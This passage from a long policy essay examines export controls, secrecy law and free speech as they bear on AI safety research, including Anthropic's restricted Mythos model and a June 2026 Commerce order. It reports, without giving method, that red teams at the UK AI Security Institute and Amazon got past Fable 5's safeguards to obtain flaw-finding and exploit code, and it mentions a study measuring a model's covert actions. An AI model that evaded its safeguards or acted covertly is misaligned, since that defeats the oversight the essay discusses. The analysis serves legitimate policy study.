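| Its transfer would give the rival a significant near-term military benefit | Probably not met, because the finding doesn't explain how to do it | Possibly met, until vendors fix the flaws |
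| The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The panel wrote these criteria for whole technologies, so applying them to one result takes some judgment. The finding alone most likely fails the third criterion and would stay unrestricted. Whether the attack methods would be restricted depends mainly on the fourth. EFF wrote that other developers were already closing the gap with Mythos. If they have closed it, the methods fail the fourth criterion, and the panel would leave the paper unrestricted even if it is dangerous.

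EFF gave no test results to support its statement, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if attackers can use a method within days. The panel recognized that someone would need to measure such leads, and it recommended that the government set up a central group of experts to compare American science with other countries'.

Many safety findings are easier to categorize. Apollo measured how often OpenAI's o3 model acts covertly. That measurement has no obvious military use, so it would be unrestricted whether or not the United States was ahead.

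Even in the gray area, the panel allowed only mild restrictions, set out in a written agreement. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part directly in a project it supported, but could not keep them out of classrooms or buildings. It could ask to see certain manuscripts when the authors sent them to a publisher and would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. If these terms applied to the university group, the Chinese student might have to leave the project, and an agency could ask the professor to remove attack code from the paper but could not require it.

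The National Academies panel said that officials should not use export regulations to deal with gray areas in government-funded university research. It also urged universities to be vigilant about taking on research whose results they could not make public.

### The 1985 directive

The Reagan administration turned much of this into policy in 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as NSDD-189. The directive defined fundamental research in much the same terms as today's export exclusion and contrasted it with proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible."

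If national security required control over federally funded research, the government was to classify it. Before funding a project, each agency had to decide whether it needed to be classified, and the agency then had to review its projects periodically. The policy was stricter than the panel's advice because it left almost no room for a gray area. The government could not restrict how scientists conducted or reported unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

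Supporters of an open rule prefer classification to licensing because it requires the government to decide early and take responsibility for its decision. Under licensing, researchers have to ask permission and are harmed by any delay.

A 1985 comment in *Physics Today*, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone that scientists had fought hard for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more cautious and reported a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive's exception for statutes did turn out to matter. In 2001, the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which represents research universities, complained that Congress had moved all satellites, including those used only for research, out of the Commerce Department's control.

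The policy has nevertheless lasted. The Association of American Universities published a later Defense Department memo under the title *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But a presidential directive can only govern how agencies use their existing powers, and Congress can change those powers.

### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. In 2004, the Air Force hired a company he partly owned to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones. He worked on the project as a consultant and brought in graduate students.

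According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. The contract also barred foreign nationals from the project, but Roth had a Chinese student, Xin Dai, work on it, and Dai eventually saw the company's weekly reports. When Roth later proposed to replace Dai with an Iranian student, the university's export control officer grew concerned. Roth told the officer that the research was in the public domain, but the officer concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad.

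Roth flew to China in May 2006 with one of the project's reports on paper and others on a flash drive. Roth's laptop held a separate weapons proposal that contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai email a paper containing project data to a Chinese professor's address. A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. Roth received a 48-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

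On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use a commercial aircraft. The judges replied that the controls covered every stage of a project meant for military drones. They also held that prosecutors had to show only that Roth knew the conduct was illegal, not that Roth knew the items were on the government's list of controlled arms.

Roth's case shows that a university post and a record of open publication don't protect a researcher who has agreed to restrictions. AI evaluators should read their access agreements with this in mind, especially if a developer shares export-controlled material. But it doesn't show that prosecutors threaten ordinary open research. Roth worked on a military contract, under the stricter rules for arms, and ignored explicit warnings. None of the grounds of appeal concerned the fundamental research exclusion, so the judges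 had no reason to define its limits.

### Encryption and the Bernstein lawsuit

The dispute over encryption is a harder test for the open rule, because the researcher wanted to publish and the government objected. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it, the source code, and instructions in English. The State Department said Snuffle was a munition and all three needed a license. It dropped the license requirement for the paper only after Bernstein sued.

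In 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its rules denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published information and fundamental research. People could export source code printed in a book, but they needed a license to export the same code on a floppy disk. Posting it online also counted as an export unless they took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it.

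In May 1999, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that the rules were a *prior restraint*, meaning that they stopped speech before publication. It found three main faults:

- Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific standard to follow.
- Officials had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline.
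- Applicants could not take a final refusal to court.

The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Code could therefore be speech even if it also made a computer do something.

The opinion never became binding law. In September 1999 the court voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but the larger group never ruled. The government later relaxed its controls on publicly available encryption source code, though not on all published encryption software.

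Supporters of openness can fairly say that the controls on published knowledge did not last, but it is less clear why. The lawsuit and business both put pressure on the government, and the National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief in the case. AI safety researchers may not find such allies, particularly if their findings embarrass large companies. The case also shows that the exclusion is fragile, since the government had written an exception for the subject it cared about most.

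### Free speech, written findings and model weights

The free-speech argument is strongest for written findings. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified such research to keep it from being published, courts would treat this as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

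Mark and Scher favor restrictions on dangerous AI and consider classification sound policy, so their view of the legal obstacles is more persuasive than an opponent's would be. A paper that measures how well a model hacks would almost certainly be safe under this standard, but working code for attacking an unpatched hospital system might not be.

Free-speech protection is less certain for model weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any rules on openly released models, relying on court decisions that had treated source code as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that programmers read source code but nobody can read billions of numbers. People use weights mainly to make a computer run a model.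 Researchers can learn something from studying weights, but they can also learn from taking apart a padlock, which isn't speech. Several other legal scholars, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also found the free-speech objection to limits on weights weak.

Courts have not settled whether weights are protected speech. The judges in Bernstein said they had no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Mark and Scher nonetheless read the opinion as denying object code protection, which is partly why they think weights are probably unprotected. Even if a court ruled that weights are speech, it might still allow limits on distributing them. In a 2001 case about software for decoding DVDs, another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

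Advocates on both sides admit limits to their arguments. EFF maintains that "code is speech" but accepts that AI models raise new questions. It also accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules if the government applies them evenly. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it left them unable to use a model at all. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Judging by the faults in the encryption rules, those protections could include specific criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court.

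The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. If the university group signs a contract that lets a developer block its paper, the free-speech argument probably won't help.

### Closed models and private companies

Like the exclusion, an open-research rule gives nobody access to a closed model, so the university group could be completely free to publish and still have nothing to publish about an unreleased model. Supporters of the rule can reply that researchers are free to study models whose weights are public. In early 2025, the Commerce Department planned to control the weights of some advanced closed models but not published weights, because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the department began to withdraw its whole rule that May. But studying an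 open model can't reveal whether a company's newest closed model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

The rule also comes from a time when the government paid for much of the research it worried about. The Corson panel concentrated on government-supported work because it expected most security problems to arise there. NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research. The export exclusion also covers privately funded work, but only if the researchers intend to publish it.

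Private companies now build the most advanced AI models and keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. This weakens the 1985 policy, because neither its promise of openness nor its system for classifying sensitive projects before the government funds them applies to the companies' work. Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research, as a precedent for classifying AI research outside government, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law first.

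A single open-research rule could protect independent researchers who publish but still let companies decide what those researchers can examine. Someone who accepts the case for openness could still support requiring developers to provide access, as long as the law clearly stated who qualified for it.

### Proposals to narrow the exclusion

Some members of Congress think the existing rule is too generous, mainly because of China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2023) concluded that China exploits the openness of American research to acquire technology and intellectual property. Taylor (2023), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reported that the committee wanted to ban joint research with Chinese organizations involved in military research. It also wanted research institutions to obtain export licenses before using certain controlled items that bear on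 national security, which would affect universities that now do such work without a license.

The committee's majority staff returned to the subject in *CCP on the Quad* (2024), which includes a section on reevaluating the security risks of joint fundamental research. Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024) reported that the committee and the House education committee wanted to ban all research collaboration with the "highest risk entities," such as Chinese defense laboratories, and proposed wider limits on joint work in dual-use, critical and emerging technologies.

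In *From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP challenged the idea behind the exclusion, arguing that calling research "fundamental" makes it "more easily exploitable." The committee cited Pentagon-funded work that it said had helped Chinese military programs in hypersonics, explosives and AI. In September 2025, Republicans on the committee counted hundreds of Pentagon-funded projects over two years that involved Chinese universities and institutes linked to the defense industry, according to AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*.

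A count of joint projects measures contact but not what China gained from it, so the individual cases matter more. If they show that open research gave China a military advantage it could not have obtained elsewhere, they are the kind of evidence the Corson panel looked for and did not find. Even then, they would not necessarily support limits on publication, because much of the committee's concern is about Chinese partners who work directly on projects, and the Corson panel had already treated that kind of contact as riskier than papers.

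These proposals would also affect AI safety research. Unless Congress made an exception for safety work, a ban based on the partner and the field would stop an American university from testing a model's safeguards with a listed Chinese laboratory, just as it would stop the two from building a better model together.

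## The case for restricting by danger, whatever the purpose

Some people think the law is right to treat those two projects alike. If a joint project teaches a Chinese defense laboratory something useful, the laboratory has learned it whether or not the partners call their work safety research. On this view, the rules should depend on how much harm a model or finding could do in the wrong hands and how well its holders protect it.

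If the university group publishes the attack code that the model wrote, even as a warning, a criminal can use it the same day. The group's access to the model carries a similar risk, because someone who steals the professor's password gets a model without safeguards, however honest the professor is.

Like a single open rule, this approach needs no definition of safety research. But officials would have to decide what counts as dangerous, which is hard for a general-purpose model because the same skill at finding flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them.

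### Licenses, secrecy and approved users

Export licensing already works largely this way, and so did the Commerce Department's short-lived 2025 rule on closed models. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule applied to the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power served as a rough substitute for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model was. Companies could not export the weights to the most restricted group of countries, which included China. In the rest of the world, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, in data centers that met strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff.

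Classification is stricter because it also keeps information from Americans who lack clearance. The government mostly classifies information it owns or pays for, but it has some power over private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or even use what they describe in a patent application. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography.

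A developer can also keep a model closed and offer it only to customers it has vetted. This needs no new law. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that leading AI companies are converging on this strategy for their best hacking models.

### Restricted data and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the main American precedent for controlling knowledge by subject. It created a category called *restricted data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. The only exceptions were data that the Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish.

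Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official. As Scher and colleagues point out, a private company can create restricted data, even by accident. The definition doesn't mention purpose, so a study of how to make a bomb less likely to explode by accident would fall under it too. The fundamental research exclusion assumes the opposite, that open research is free of restrictions unless a rule imposes them. Congress loosened the restricted data system in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the data and build a civilian nuclear industry.

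In 1979 the government used the law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, had no security clearance and relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. That September, after a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case as moot and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment.

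The case gives some support to both sides. A judge stopped a magazine from printing an article because of its subject, which American courts very rarely allow. But the order lasted only about six months, and it became useless once one other publication had the information. Secrecy by subject is hardest to maintain when outsiders can work out the information themselves, as AI researchers often can. The nuclear comparison is also weak because someone who knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industrial effort to build one, while someone who has attack code needs only a computer. A leak in AI could therefore do harm sooner, and the government would have no scarce material like uranium to guard.

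### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June it released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards that redirect some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic has sold both lines since then, except for a few weeks that month when export controls took them off the market.

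Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, but only vetted cybersecurity defenders and life scientists can use it as Mythos. Anthropic restricts the model's abilities in these two fields because they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. It sells the rest of the model to everyone.

The safeguards have little effect on many users. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The safeguards limit biologists much more. In August, Fable 5 was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research."

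Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
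| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the U.S. government |

Applicants must prove who they are and describe their security work. Organizations must also confirm they protect their accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security program, evidence of its own skill, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target approves each test.

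These conditions fit the idea that rules should depend on the item and the security around it, but they also take purpose into account. Anthropic asks what applicants plan to do and refuses any request with a stated malicious intent. It also bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. A company that sells dangerous abilities to outsiders probably has to ask how they will be used.

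Anthropic worked with the U.S. government to set up a separate program for life scientists. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August, when most biology and chemistry researchers still had to use weaker models.

### Whether safety researchers qualify

The university group would have trouble getting the access it wants through the Cyber Verification Program. The professor could apply for Defense Access as an individual, or the university could apply for the whole group. But the group wants to test whether the model can write working exploits, which falls under Red Team Access. The evidence required for that tier suits companies' own red teams, testing firms and government teams. A professor and four doctoral students don't clearly match any of these.

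The program is also meant to help people use the model to test software, while the group wants to test the model itself. It covers security work on an organization's own systems and independent searches for flaws that the researcher reports responsibly. Anthropic names no route into the program for research that tests the model.

Even if the group were approved, the program would adjust only the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the group might still run into refusals. The program wouldn't help a researcher who wanted to test the biology safeguards or find out whether the model deceives its users. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues had objected to the same phrase in companies' earlier promises to security researchers.

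OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, works in a similar way. OpenAI describes it as a framework based on identity and trust, and users who pass stricter checks get more powerful tools. In April, OpenAI added new tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list with OpenAI's attempt to reach as many defenders as it safely could. The two companies' approaches have become more similar since Anthropic began accepting individuals.

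OpenAI may ask applicants about their security skills and planned defensive work, and it limits access to internal use. Its terms for biology are narrower. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with good aims.

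OpenAI did give GPT-5.4-Cyber to two safety evaluators, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could test its hacking abilities and safeguards. That is close to what the university group wants, but both evaluators are government bodies.

### A draft treaty to restrict AI research

The broadest proposal of this kind is a treaty, which the United States and China would lead, to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*. It was drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

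The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none.

The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on training alone would gradually stop working as better methods let developers do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that in roughly a week, and the draft would let people own that many without monitoring.

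The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train models outside monitored data centers or to get around the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, the body could arrange interviews with researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

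The draft would still allow a fair amount of safety work. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if the work doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could grant exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations. The university group could continue its tests, because prompting an existing model doesn't change it. The group could probably even publish its attack code, since the code would not help anyone build superintelligence. Anthropic's access programs, by contrast, are meant to prevent the harm that such code could do. Systems that restrict by danger can therefore restrict very different things, depending on which danger their designers had in mind.

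The draft treaty has no general exemption for research aimed at safety. If a technique made models more honest and also much more capable, the treaty would restrict it whatever its inventor intended. One suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the treaty might make some of the experiments they would need illegal.

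In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days. After that, a change would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Researchers could ask for a ruling or a change, but the articles on research set no deadline for an answer and give no right of appeal. The Ninth Circuit had criticized the encryption rules for similar gaps.

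Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments currently lack the will to adopt their plan. They also concede that a few people with ordinary computers might secretly develop a new kind of AI. Their reasoning about computing costs is sound if the trend continues, but it justifies such broad limits only for someone who shares their fear of superintelligence. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks would have little reason to ban more efficient chips.

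### Where export controls can act on open weights

Approved-user programs depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor, as an article on AI outputs in Just Security explains. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints."

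The supply of hardware is one such point. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that effective controls focus on chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory and the know-how behind models. It expects such controls to delay China's progress and raise its costs, but not to stop it (FDD, 2025). Hardware still matters after a model is public, because some open models need specialized machines to run. Others are small enough to run on a personal device, and chip controls do very little about those.

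The government could also act between training and publication, while only one company has the weights. The 2025 rule did not bar developers from publishing. A rule that did would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. It would also miss most of the models at issue because, as Hedlin notes, most of the capable open models are Chinese. American officials can limit the chips a Chinese company buys, but they can't require it to get a license before it posts its own weights.

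China's government could cut off foreign access to Chinese open models. In October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on AI, which made foreign users worry about losing that access. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, described the plan as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply, not that it was about to.

Once the weights are public, no license can recall the copies. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities. It also argues that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States. That argument is hard to answer, because an American criminal who downloads a model in the United States hasn't exported anything.

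Keeping a model from the university group protects nobody if its weights are already public, since attackers can download them too. Restricting access to a closed model can help until an open model catches up. According to Hedlin, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

### Whether the restrictions slow defenders

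Critics object that attackers will eventually get these abilities, and that restrictions keep defenders from using them until then. Supporters reply that giving selected defenders access first gives them a head start. Project Glasswing aimed to do this, and Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to the project.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another option, giving people the model's results without access to the model itself. The greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. A security product can instead run Mythos in the background and give the customer a list of suggested fixes, without letting the customer ask for an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain with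 little money.

This works well for a hospital that wants to fix its software, because the hospital needs the patch and doesn't particularly need to talk to the model. It works less well for people whose job is to attack systems to test them, because they need the exploit itself. They have to apply for Red Team Access, and Anthropic says high demand has pushed those reviews past the two-week target.

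The head start is also short. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's forecast that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A defender who waits several weeks for approval loses a good part of that head start.

Anthropic argues in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck for defenders has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching the many that its models find. If so, giving more people the ability to find flaws would help less than critics suppose. But defenders outside the program also need time to patch, and they may start later if they learn about their flaws later. Anthropic is also judging the effects of its own restrictions, and it sells the products it recommends as a substitute.

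Neither answer helps researchers who study the models. A list of patches can show that Mythos found a flaw, but not how often it fails, whether it would write an exploit on request, or how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.

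## Whether existing rules already protect safety research: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, so people studying them suddenly lost access. Some people think safety researchers need no special status because export law already exempts published information and fundamental research. The June order tests that view because it applied export controls to AI models, which many safety researchers study.

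### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic put Fable on general sale and released Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that its own staff, the U.S. government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

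On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, wrote that colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak," according to The Stack. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report preceded the government's order.

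The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) cited sources who said the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

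The order was an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item needs an export license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide but kept its older models available.

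Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Fable remained under the original order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

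### The government's reasons

The government had a serious reason to act quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who fully defeated them would have that ability through an ordinary account. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

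Sacks said the Amazon finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a last resort. According to InfoQ (2026), he also said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return to general release as soon as possible. The government lifted the order within three weeks, which fits that account. Davies's results also partly support the government, because the UK team had gotten harmful answers out of Fable within hours.

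Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, wrote that they involved defensive security work, not mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that 54 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter to the government.

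The disagreement is partly about what the finding meant for Fable's other safeguards. A bypass that exposes only ordinary skills does little harm, but it may lead to a worse one. On June 12, officials could not be sure whether this one would. They could have asked for more testing while the model stayed online, but attackers might have found a worse bypass before the testers did.

Outsiders can't judge whether that risk justified a shutdown, because the government has not published its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said such risk assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both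 were "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order implied.

No common standard existed for deciding how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to draft one, which would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. The government might have scored it differently, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

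Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A federal judge ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That ruling did not concern the June order, so it is weak evidence about the Commerce Department's motives.

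### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under Section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

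The bureau usually aims is-informed letters at particular trades. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the bureau has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and that public restrictions often follow. The June letter instead covered two products and all foreign persons worldwide. A risk involving Chinese or Russian intelligence does not clearly explain why a Canadian would need a license, though officials could answer that a spy can open an account from Canada under a false name. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds.

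Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the export regulations, so an is-informed letter under that section can't impose a license requirement on published information or fundamental research. But a researcher who wanted to rely on these exclusions would need to show that they covered what the government was trying to control.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that a control on an AI model might cover. The three affect very different groups of people.

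| What the government controls | Who needs a license to receive it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees and others who handle the weights, but not ordinary users | The best fit of the three, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | Officials would have to say which controlled items the answers help someone develop or use |
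| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department has treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could be counterproductive because it could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's order went further and covered the models themselves. Mayer Brown points out that the order never identified the controlled items that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

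### Whether remote use is a "release"

For users inside the United States, the order depended on treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security had taken the opposite view of remote software in its three advisory opinions on cloud services. Companies had relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

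The Harvard Law Review essay finds more support for the older view in the deemed-export rule, which covers source code but not object code, the version a computer runs. The rule doesn't treat handing over object code as a release, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to something like the source. Someone who only uses a model through the internet gets even less than object code.

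The department's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. A foreign laboratory could send a closed model an enormous number of questions and reproduce much of what makes it valuable without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this.

The essay answers that sharing object code doesn't count as a release just because someone might reconstruct the source code, so giving access to a model shouldn't count as one just because someone might distill it. This argument works well for ordinary users. It is less convincing for a laboratory that is copying a model, because the transfer is then already happening. That concern would justify limits on bulk querying by competitors, but the June order also covered a student who sends a few hundred prompts.

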